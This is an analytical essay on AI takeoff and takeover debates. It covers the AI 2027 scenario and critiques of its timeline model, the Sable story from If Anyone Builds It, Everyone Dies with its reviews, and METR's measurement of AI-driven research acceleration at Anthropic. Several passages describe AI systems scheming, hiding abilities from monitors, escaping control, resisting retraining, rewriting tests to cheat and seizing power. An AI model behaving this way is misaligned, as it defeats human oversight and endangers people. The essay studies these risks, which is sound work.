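If the step from median to best takes 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation gives 60 years. The 19-year estimate also implies returns to research of about 4, well above Davidson's figures.

The authors estimated the multiplier of 25 in three ways. First, they listed every way that AI researchers could save time and multiplied the savings, which gave 417, but they set this aside because it felt too high. The second method started with staff who work 30 times faster but make progress only about seven times faster because they share the same chips. It then added more copies, raised everyone to the level of the best, and subtracted something for the blind spots the copies would share, which gave 26. The third method adjusted a survey of five people who had worked at leading AI companies, and gave 24. The agreement between the last two is less impressive than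 it looks, because both use the same estimate of how much better the best researchers are, which comes from eight of the authors' friends.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies on intuition, and its ranges are very wide. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but the 80 percent range runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The story therefore shows one of the quicker outcomes of a model in which takeoff could also stall for decades.

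### Why they wrote a story

The AI Futures Project complains that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. Writing a detailed scenario forces the writer to notice questions that are easy to miss in an abstract argument, such as when a company would stop releasing its best models. Dated predictions also let readers judge years later who was right. The project could point to a scenario from August 2021 in which Kokotajlo got many things wrong but anticipated restrictions on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step before answering. AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, and the project offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

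All this detail makes the story as a whole less probable, though people often judge a more detailed story to be more probable, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that the detail lowers the probability, but he still thinks it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones.

The scenario's detail makes it easier to see many of its assumptions about which abilities AI will gain first. In the story, AI masters coding before it learns to choose good experiments, because code is easier to score. It automates AI research before most other work, because AI companies want that most and already have the data. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers at Epoch AI, argue for the opposite order. They say research needs such a broad set of abilities that AI may master it after ordinary labor.

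The scenario also assumes that in spring 2027 OpenBrain lets its AIs reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, before anyone has good tools for reading them. AI 2027 says that if AI were still reasoning mostly in honest English when it automated research, people would notice bad goals much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A reader can change this one detail and follow the consequences, as Dennett recommended doing with any thought experiment.

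In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that under the scenario's assumptions, the intelligence explosion ends with "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged", because better software needs no new factories or permits. Companies may not release many new models during the explosion, since they would rather use their chips to speed it up. The best freely available AI is a year or two behind, so it is only slightly better than AI was before the explosion began.

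This is the same world in which skip-ahead scenarios begin. AI 2027 includes the weaker systems and gives reasons why they come and go inside one company, too quickly to change much outside it. Most of the argument depends on the multipliers, and a critic who accepts them can object to little except the ending.

### titotal's examination of the timelines model

The story also depends on a superhuman coder arriving by March 2027, and the evidence for that date came from a separate model. titotal, the pseudonymous computational physicist who also wrote the essay about the falling apple, examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The simpler version of the model starts from AI's time horizon, defined here as the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The horizon begins at 15 minutes in 2025 and at first doubles every four and a half months.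 The model assigns about 40 percent probability to each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before.

If *T* is the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each one shortens, all the doublings together take

*T* + *T*(1 − α) + *T*(1 − α)² + … = *T*/α,

or 45 months. The time horizon then becomes infinite, wherever it started. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, which was Lifland's threshold. The starting point matters a great deal if the doubling time is constant, but hardly at all on the authors' curve:

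| Time horizon in 2025 | Months to threshold, constant doubling time | Months to threshold, each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 | 45 |

So an AI that can't do anything useful would become a superhuman coder only eight months later than a real one. A Reddit user who entered 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation found that the most likely date was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

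titotal also showed that the historical data can't identify the right curve. There were only 11 data points. The authors' type of curve and a simpler one fit them about equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. In addition, the curve that the authors called exponential wasn't, because they added a speed-up from AI research to it. In their preferred, more complicated model, the forecasters chose a key date themselves instead of using the result of the curve they had fitted to the data. A graph that the team had shared as AI 2027's prediction didn't come from the model either.

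Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found real mistakes, and they paid a $500 reward. They agreed that the graph was misleading and withdrew one of their arguments for the curve, but they still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland argued that waiting for good data on every relevant factor would mean leaving most of them out. He also argued that, for a person, going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. He and Kokotajlo considered their forecast the best available and invited others to improve on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also thanks titotal for the substance of the critique, but finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

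The simulations made the date look better supported than it was, though Lifland is right that someone who has to make a forecast can't avoid judgement. titotal's critique weakens the case for the date much more than the case for the order of events, because even if a superhuman coder arrived in 2032, superintelligence could still follow a year later. Whether it would depends on the takeoff forecast, which titotal didn't examine.

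### Buterin's objection about defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the ending in July 2025. He accepted most of the story for the sake of argument, but pointed out that the leading AI acquires almost unlimited power by 2030 while everyone else's defences remain roughly as they are today. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by then, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors, and people might wear devices that detect an infection and make the treatment on the spot. He therefore doubted that a bioweapon would kill everyone cleanly, as it does in the story.

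Kokotajlo (2025) replied passage by passage in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, arguing mainly that nobody in that ending has a trustworthy superintelligence to build the defences. The first superintelligences all have the wrong goals, and they use their lead to buy up rivals or drive them out of business. He thought an honest AI six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson disagreed, arguing that an attacker also needs years to build physical infrastructure, so a defender that starts six months late may still finish in time.

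Davidson and Kokotajlo also discussed whether a hostile AI could refuse to build defences without giving itself away. Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts separately for theirs, and become suspicious if the AI missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would agree on what a missing project proved. The public doesn't want OpenAI to gather unaccountable power, he said, but people can't agree on whether its conduct is sinister or merely different from what they would like. He conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but in the story its leaders trust it.

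Yudkowsky objected that defences tend to come late even when progress is gradual. Chatbots had worsened some users' delusions, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of them.

Buterin's criticism weakens the ending. Kokotajlo admitted that a real conflict would probably be messier than the story, which he and his co-authors had kept simple and short, and he agreed that a later date would leave more room for defence. But Buterin's alternative also depends on the order of events, since it assumes that several parties will have trustworthy AI before the leading AI can sabotage it. This has partly happened in cybersecurity, where Anthropic chose to give defenders a two-month head start. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and it released a similar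 model for general use, with safeguards, in June.

### Adoption as the slow step

In *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a very different account of the future. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the slow process of changing how people and organisations work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators insist on evidence. People would have time to learn how to control each kind of system before relying on it, and much of their work would be supervising AI.

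The AI Futures Project replied that the main disagreement comes earlier. It expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and expects the resulting AI to do things Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new AI, but an AI company can give one to its researchers the day it works. If AI research needs nothing outside the company, slow adoption elsewhere won't delay the loop, but it will leave the outside world less prepared when superintelligence arrives. Slow adoption also makes it hard to combine Narayanan and Kapoor's argument with Buterin's, since the air filters and sensors would have to spread quickly through the slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

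*AI as Normal Technology* also makes assumptions about the order of events. It assumes that reliable supervision will come before people hand over important decisions, and that AI will keep needing people and institutions for some essential part of its own improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence, and they expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They point to a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

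AI 2027 has the same gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, but closes it in five months. Among the 2026 tests of AI as a researcher, *TASTE* suggests the gap is still wide, while *TasteVal* suggests it is closing. If the gap stays open for ten years, companies will have superhuman coders without an intelligence explosion. Institutions will then have time to adapt, but they will have very little if the gap closes as fast as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect.

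### The record by the end of 2026

The AI 2027 team has changed its dates more than its order of events. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was already 2030 when the story came out, and a later note on the website explains that 2027 had been the most likely single year, not the median. An update in May 2025 made the model's median about a year and a half later, but still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced both forecasts that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A major reason was that the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

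In early 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. It judged that the measurable ones were coming true at very roughly 65 percent of the story's pace, while most of the descriptive ones were on schedule. At a steady 65 percent, events the story places in December 2027 would happen around May 2029.

Some of the scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 were more accurate than others. As predicted, coding agents became useful before general personal assistants. Hacking ability arrived earlier than predicted. In the story, AI nearly matches the best human hackers in early 2027, and OpenBrain then decides not to release its new model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos for similar reasons in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain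 in finding flaws was unclear.

Some evidence supports the story's account of turmoil among junior programmers in late 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Studies in other countries found weaker effects or none.

The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate. In its mid-2026, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research and merge the country's best laboratories, but nothing like this is publicly known to have happened. The scenario also gives one American company a clear lead, but no company has one, since Anthropic and OpenAI have released models of similar ability. One member of the scenario's team had already moved away from this assumption in a comment on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, while expecting that in a few years a single company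 might lead by a couple of months. The size of the lead matters for the ending, because the leader's AI has less time to sabotage rivals that are only weeks behind.

A reader who thinks reality is ahead of the story can also point to what AI does unsupervised. In the story, Agent-1 in early 2026 is "bad at even simple long-horizon tasks" and needs careful management. By late 2026, real agents were working for days at a time and had proved famous conjectures in mathematics. The story includes no such proofs up to September 2027.

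The main evidence that reality is behind the scenario comes from time horizons. The scenario requires AI that can complete software tasks lasting years, with 80 percent reliability, by March 2027. METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with 50 percent reliability, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they will reach tasks of one working year in autumn 2028, and reaching 80 percent reliability will take longer. The companies' unreleased models are stronger, but they would have to be more than six doublings ahead to match the scenario.

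In the story, OpenBrain in early 2026 improves its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, and by the end of the year twice as fast. These multipliers are harder to check because no leading company runs a second research team without AI for comparison, though Anthropic tried to measure its own acceleration in 2026. METR's trend gives only a crude, indirect test. Time horizons were doubling about every four months when the story came out. Because algorithms account for half of progress, a multiplier of 1.5 should shorten this to about 3.2 months, and a multiplier of 2 to about 2.7. The measured doubling time of 3.6 months suggests a smaller speed-up than the story's, if other influences on the trend stayed the same.

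But 3.6 months is also almost exactly the disputed curve's average doubling time over its first 19 months, before any speed-up from AI research. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months fits equally well, so titotal's complaint that the data aren't enough to tell such curves apart still holds. The two will soon diverge, because between November 2026 and June 2028 the constant trend multiplies the time horizon by nearly 40 and the disputed curve by more than 5,000.

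## The Sable story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Five months after AI 2027 came out, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The book is for general readers and calls for a worldwide halt to the race toward superintelligence. Chapters seven to nine tell the story of an AI called Sable. Several reviewers who also worry about superintelligence objected that the book neglects the weaker systems that would come first. Christiano had made a similar objection to the nanotechnology story. The book's defenders answered that its argument holds however gradually AI improves.

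### The story and its purpose

A company called Galvanic has trained Sable, which differs from the chatbots of 2025 in three ways. It has a long-term memory, it reasons mostly in lists of numbers instead of words, and it performs better the more chips it runs on at once. Galvanic gives it some hard mathematics problems and runs it overnight on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. According to the book's figures, quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable's reasoning that night takes more than a trillion of these lists. If each were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need 14,000 years to think as much.

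During the night Sable forms aims of its own, and its thinking changes in a way Galvanic's monitoring can't follow. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but doesn't, because it wants to avoid attention. Copies of Sable later escape the company's control, gather money, computers and human helpers, and hold back rival AI projects. Sable puts off making itself much smarter because it isn't sure a smarter version would share its aims. Instead it causes a pandemic, and people give it more and more computing power to look for cures and replace lost workers. Eventually it solves its own alignment problem and becomes superintelligent, and humanity dies.

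In the book's online supplement, under *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the story is meant to illustrate the abstract arguments of the book's first part, not to forecast events. They set it close to the present because that was easier to write. They call it "more plausible, and thus less realistic", since the real future will contain odd details that nobody would believe in a story. They think they can predict the ending but not the route, because almost all routes lead to the same ending.

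The supplement sketches three other openings. A breakthrough in lifelong learning could make AI far more general, or progress could stall for a decade until somebody finds a better algorithm. Or AI could spread through the economy without any breakthrough. People would patch its faults, and things would be mostly fine until "some Tuesday that starts out like any other", when the AIs would become able to push people aside if they acted together.

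The gradual opening is the one the critics care about, but Yudkowsky and Soares give it only a few sentences. Neither one story nor ten by the same authors could show that almost all routes lead to the same outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their case has to rest on the arguments in the book's first part. They invite doubters to write their own detailed stories, and report that the optimistic ones usually make AI unrealistically weak or easy to align.

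### Collier's review and Harms's reply

Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the book spends two sentences on fast takeoff and never defends the idea, though she thinks the book's conclusion depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test" and that people almost never solve a hard technical problem without learning from their mistakes. Collier argues that this assumes today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn from them. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects people to have more than one shot.

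She also doubted that evidence about modern AI had much effect on the book's conclusions. The book argues that AI will have strange aims because developers grow it through training and can't write values into it by hand. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. This doesn't refute the book, since a conclusion can be true even if the original argument for it was wrong. The newer argument does depend on how training works, which researchers can study in existing systems.

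Max Harms, a novelist who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that most of the book's argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Superintelligence may be possible, alien, hard to train into kindness and inclined to seek power whether it takes a month or thirty years to arrive. He compared the single try to deflecting a newly discovered asteroid. Engineers already have spacecraft and useful knowledge, but they get only one try because failure would kill everyone, and this would be true even if the asteroid were an ordinary one. Harms considered work on current AI relevant but insufficient.

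Harms is right that "there is only one try" and "practice is useless" are separate claims, which Collier's review treats as one. But Harms's comparison with deflecting an asteroid favors practice more than his argument requires. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and measured how much its orbit changed, and the same physics would apply to a dangerous one. An AI, however, might behave differently once the stakes are real. Harms himself notes that an AI too weak to take over may not scheme, because it would gain nothing by it, so the first dangerous AI could also be the first to scheme seriously. He calls this a hard question and says that it could go either way.

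### Whether every superintelligence could take over

In Clara Collier's follow-up to Harms, she withdrew her claim that the book needs a full intelligence explosion. She still thought its story needed a radical break between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. She also objected to the way Harms had defined the "It" of the title, as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. This "smuggles in a lot of hidden assumptions", she wrote. Written out in steps, the argument she was attacking is:

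1. "It" is a misaligned superintelligence that is able to take over the world.
2. If anyone builds "it", it will take over the world.
3. Every misaligned superintelligence is an "it".
4. So if anyone builds a misaligned superintelligence, it will take over the world.

Step 2 follows almost directly from the definition. Step 3 is a claim about the world, which is easy to miss because the word "superintelligence" appears in both. Collier thinks an AI could be a superintelligence in the usual sense and still fail to take over. The biologists she asked doubted that anyone could do the bioengineering in these stories without many slow experiments, and she suspects that persuasion and prediction have similar limits. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and where the outcome depends on how people and other AIs respond.

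Collier calls takeover a "two-place function" because it depends on the world as well as the AI. Suppose an AI has an ability of 1,000 on some scale and can take over any world whose defences are below that. A world that has never seen strong AI has defences of 600. Another world has spent three years using AIs with abilities of 700 and 900 to repair software and guard laboratories, which has raised its defences to 1,200. The AI can take over the first world but not the second.

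Yudkowsky and Soares think those three years would barely improve the world's defences. Under *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they point out that if one country makes its DNA-synthesis companies screen orders, a laboratory elsewhere may still accept the rejected orders for enough money. American regulators have struggled to close a known hole in the telephone network that lets foreign spies listen to officials' calls. They add that any AI clever enough to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous too, and that any superintelligence that can do good in the world can also do harm.

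The telephone network is good evidence that governments leave known security holes open. The claim about securing the internet assumes that dangerous AI will arrive before AI that can build adequate defences. Anthropic's decision to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview first is weak evidence against that assumption, since the model could help secure important software without being able to take over the world. But protecting selected organisations is much less than securing the internet. The point about good and ill is also less decisive than it sounds, because an AI whose only output is proofs that a simple program checks has far fewer ways to do harm than one that runs factories.

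### How new Sable's abilities are

Collier wrote that Sable "wakes up overnight" with a completely new ability and desire to escape. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where they were arguing, thought she had misread the story. Galvanic's engineers had chosen to make Sable reason in numbers, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention that in 2024 AI models were already thinking about how to avoid retraining. Habryka counted three technical advances behind Sable, and thought a list of the advances between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be about as long. Another commenter compared Sable's behavior to that of real models that had rewritten tests to cheat at coding, and argued that with more time to think, the same tendency would lead an AI to get around any restrictions that kept it from a solution.

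Collier asked why the lessons from earlier models wouldn't help contain Sable if it only does more of what they did. Habryka answered that such lessons have often failed to carry over. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2024 users were still finding that the refusals were weaker in Portuguese. Collier replied that plenty of supervision methods have worked well. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that an AI's "deep" capabilities will defeat its makers' "shallow" tricks. Collier called this "just a decision about how to use adjectives" and asked how anyone could tell a deep solution from a shallow one before it failed.

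Habryka was right about several details of the story, though he expects reality to be a bit more continuous. A commenter then restated Collier's point without the mistakes, saying that Sable becomes more capable on the same night that its overseers lose the ability to follow its thoughts. The commenter thought the book's argument could survive this objection too, because an update might make an AI's reasoning unreadable without making the AI any more capable, and the monitoring would still fail. Supervision could therefore fail suddenly even if ability improves smoothly, and a graph of test scores wouldn't show the failure coming.

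Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, objects in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025) to the technique that lets Sable use so many chips. He calls it a "deus ex machina" that turns a world of competing, gradually improving AIs into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He says that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, this is their real disagreement with everyone else and they should argue for it; otherwise, it rigs the story in their favour.

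Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to this kind of criticism that Yudkowsky and Soares took the overnight run from real life. When they were starting to write that part, OpenAI's o3 had just finished its run on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles. He considers the story a gradual takeoff, because Sable stalls at around human level. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that the choice of a slow version was deliberate. In a faster version, Galvanic could have ordered Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story would have gone almost straight to the ending.

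The careers organisation 80,000 Hours retold the story in a video, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, with most of the new technology removed. In this version, Sable reasons in text and runs as many separate copies. AI in Context, which made the video, wanted to show that better versions of existing AI might be enough for the story to work. This addresses Alexander's complaint about the technique, but the new model still has to be considerably more capable than the previous one. Otherwise the previous model could have tried something similar, less competently.

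In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, raised the more practical quibble that a real company would increase the number of chips gradually instead of going straight to 200,000. A commenter, Vaniver, asked how much this would help. If Galvanic tried 200 chips, then 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000, and the bad behavior began at 40,000, the first run to show it would be the largest, and by then Sable might be able to hide it.

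Let *n*₁ be the number of chips at which the bad behavior begins and *n*₂ the number at which the AI can hide it. A company that starts below *n*₁ and multiplies its chips by *k* each time is sure to catch the behavior only if

*k* ≤ *n*₂/*n*₁.

If the behavior appears at 40,000 chips (*n*₁) and the AI can hide it from 100,000 (*n*₂), tenfold steps from 200 miss it, while doubling from 200 gives one run, at 51,200 chips, that reveals it. But if the AI can hide the behavior from 45,000 chips onward, doubling misses it too. Nobody knows the ratio of *n*₂ to *n*₁ in advance, so "gradual" has no fixed meaning. Steps that look small on a graph of ability may still be too large for testers to catch the behavior.

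### The premises missing from the title

Shlegeris liked most of the book and recommends it to general readers. His main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares move back and forth between two claims. One is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's, everyone will die. The other is the title, which has no such condition. Shlegeris has a lot of sympathy for the narrower claim, at least if it is about AI takeover, since he isn't sure that an AI that took over would kill everyone. He thinks it takes an extra premise to get from a superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, to the title, and he sees two candidates:

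- Superintelligence will in fact arrive in a world much like today's, either because it comes very soon or because weaker AI has little effect.
- The world may be very different by then, but the differences won't change the outcome.

Shlegeris relied on the premise of an unchanged world about five years earlier, before he changed his mind about takeoff speeds. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares now rely on the other premise, that the changes won't matter, and say almost nothing to support it. They need P(*T* | *S*, *W*₁), for a world with strong earlier systems, to be nearly as high as P(*T* | *S*, *W*₀), for a world without them. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* thought that three years of work with near-human AI would make takeover about three times less likely. This is one person's judgement, but if it's even roughly right, the claim in the book's title is false.

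Another commenter defended the book by pointing out that its first chapter does limit the prediction to AI built with anything like current techniques and "the present understanding of AI". But people who expect AI to improve gradually also expect that understanding to improve, so the prediction might no longer apply by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. One of the book's defenders in the exchange with Collier rejected this argument as "dumb", because what matters is how good alignment research will be when superintelligence arrives. The same person conceded that the book doesn't prove that everyone will certainly die.

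Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher, gave a better reason to think the differences won't matter enough. He thinks alignment research is still at the stage of alchemy because nobody really understands its principles. On his reading, Shlegeris hopes AI can help researchers get from alchemy to a moon landing that works the first time, in about three years. Scher considers this plan only "moderately crazy", but thinks anyone who hears about it should be very worried.

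Evidence since 2021 has also made the premise of an unchanged world somewhat more plausible. One commenter noted that AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad before it had much effect on the economy, which few people expected. If AI keeps passing tests much faster than institutions adopt it, superintelligence could arrive while hospitals, power grids and governments look much as they do now. But AI companies and their researchers, who would have to do most of the safety work, would still have changed a great deal.

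### MacAskill's chain of AIs

The philosopher Will MacAskill's review of the book, posted on X, centers on the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip this crucial period, in which AI could do huge amounts of safety research and people would get a much better idea of what the first superintelligence will be like. He pictures people aligning an AI slightly below human level, then working with it to align the next one, and so on.

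Bensinger took this as advice to race ahead and hope, and MacAskill said Bensinger had misunderstood him. MacAskill puts the risk of AI takeover at between 1 and 10 percent, supports monitoring of computing power, and wants ways to slow down an intelligence explosion. He would rather people tried every measure that helps a little than relied entirely on a global ban. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at today's pace. He also sees a 10 to 20 percent chance of a much larger explosion.

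MacAskill accepts that the book calls current work insufficient, not irrelevant. But he asks how anyone could be so confident of this, when the work would include research done with the help of near-human AI, and keeping such AI under control could give people more time. Bensinger expects researchers and weak AI to make "basically none" of the progress that alignment needs, because it requires a deep understanding of intelligence. He thinks an AI too simple to notice that its aims conflict with people's is probably also too simple to provide that understanding. The 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues show that AI can already correct many known faults in small models, but Bensinger could call those corrections shallow patches. Nobody has yet tested whether they hold in an AI that could overpower humanity.

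Suppose MacAskill's chain has five links, and each attempt to align the next AI fails one time in five. If any failure were fatal, the chain would succeed only 33 percent of the time. If people could notice and repair every failure in the first four links, and only a failure in the fifth were fatal, the success rate would rise to 80 percent, which is just the chance that the last attempt works. To do better, people would have to use what they learned from the first four links to make the fifth more reliable.

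The repairs also take time. Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, warns in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a rapid intelligence explosion would by default leave no time for "slow trial and error". The warning is about the many problems such an explosion would bring, but it also applies to MacAskill's chain. If each link lasts only a few weeks, people may have to start on the next before they know whether the last one worked.

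### What gradual progress changes

Bensinger illustrates the problem with a ruler who tries to prevent a coup by giving a general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed. Every earlier test of the general's loyalty took place when the general had nothing to gain by rebelling. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and train away the thought "Would a coup succeed yet?", the training would still have to hold on the day when the answer was yes.

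This argument doesn't need a jump in ability. If some AI eventually becomes able to win, there will be a first one that can, however gradually AIs improve. Competition doesn't necessarily help, because the first to become able to win could be a group of AIs. Although the story has only one AI as smart as Sable, Harms quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day.

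But an AI's chance of winning would probably rise gradually, which the general's story obscures. Suppose five successive AIs would have a 1, 5, 20, 50 and 90 percent chance of taking over if they tried. If each one tried as soon as it could, there would be a 75 percent chance that the first three all failed, giving people three disasters to learn from before the fourth attempt. Patient AIs would wait, and people might see no warning. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon with a successor that had different aims would have a reason to hurry.

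Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such failures to help much. Under *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that a superintelligence wouldn't make clumsy mistakes, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker AI. Under *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they add that warnings don't help people who don't know what to do about them. But an AI with a 20 percent chance of winning isn't much weaker than one with a 50 percent chance, and researchers would learn more from its failure than from a chatbot's mistakes.

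Gradual progress therefore helps people prepare better for a single decisive try, but they still don't get another after an AI has won. Harms is right about this and Collier's review was wrong, unless the world's defences improve so quickly that no AI ever becomes able to win. But having only one try doesn't determine how likely people are to succeed. In his review of the book, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the problem to landing on Mars, whose conditions engineers can only approximate beforehand. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999. In 2012 it successfully lowered the Curiosity rover to the surface on cables from a hovering platform, a method nobody had used on Mars before.

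NASA had a reliable theory of gravity and rockets. AI developers have no comparable theory, and an AI may be trying to pass their tests. These are good reasons to expect practice on weaker AI to be less useful than practice for a Mars landing, and to want a much longer period of it. But for the book's title to hold if AI improves gradually, Yudkowsky and Soares need the practice to be nearly worthless, and these differences aren't a reason to expect that. A large jump in capability just before the decisive try would make much of the practice worthless, which is why Collier kept looking for one in the story.

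The amount of practice also depends on the speed of AI progress, which Harms leaves out of the core argument. The most useful AIs to study are those just too weak to win. If AI research sped up as much as MacAskill expects, a model that would lead the field for eight months at today's pace would lead for about two.

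## Measured acceleration inside Anthropic, 2026

Nearly every dispute about takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and for years people outside AI companies had to guess. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR tried to measure this speedup inside Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because of AI. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version, so outsiders have been debating the causes and consequences with little of the data.

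### What METR saw and what it could publish

A small METR team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try them, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

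METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. That left outsiders without an independent figure for this split, which is one factor in whether safety research can keep up.

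Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the material because it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to give its overall conclusions and to point out where the cuts mattered, but it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

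METR adds that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### A line that got steeper

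METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The published part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR plotted models' scores over time, dating each unreleased model to the day when most Anthropic employees could use it. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

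| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of METR's team, from all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

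The 95 percent interval covers only errors in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the tests. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters because an index of ability has no natural unit. Going from 80 to 90 percent on a test may be a bigger step than going from 50 to 60, depending on how much harder the remaining questions are. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2021, when he asked Christiano what would go on the vertical axis of the graph.

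METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

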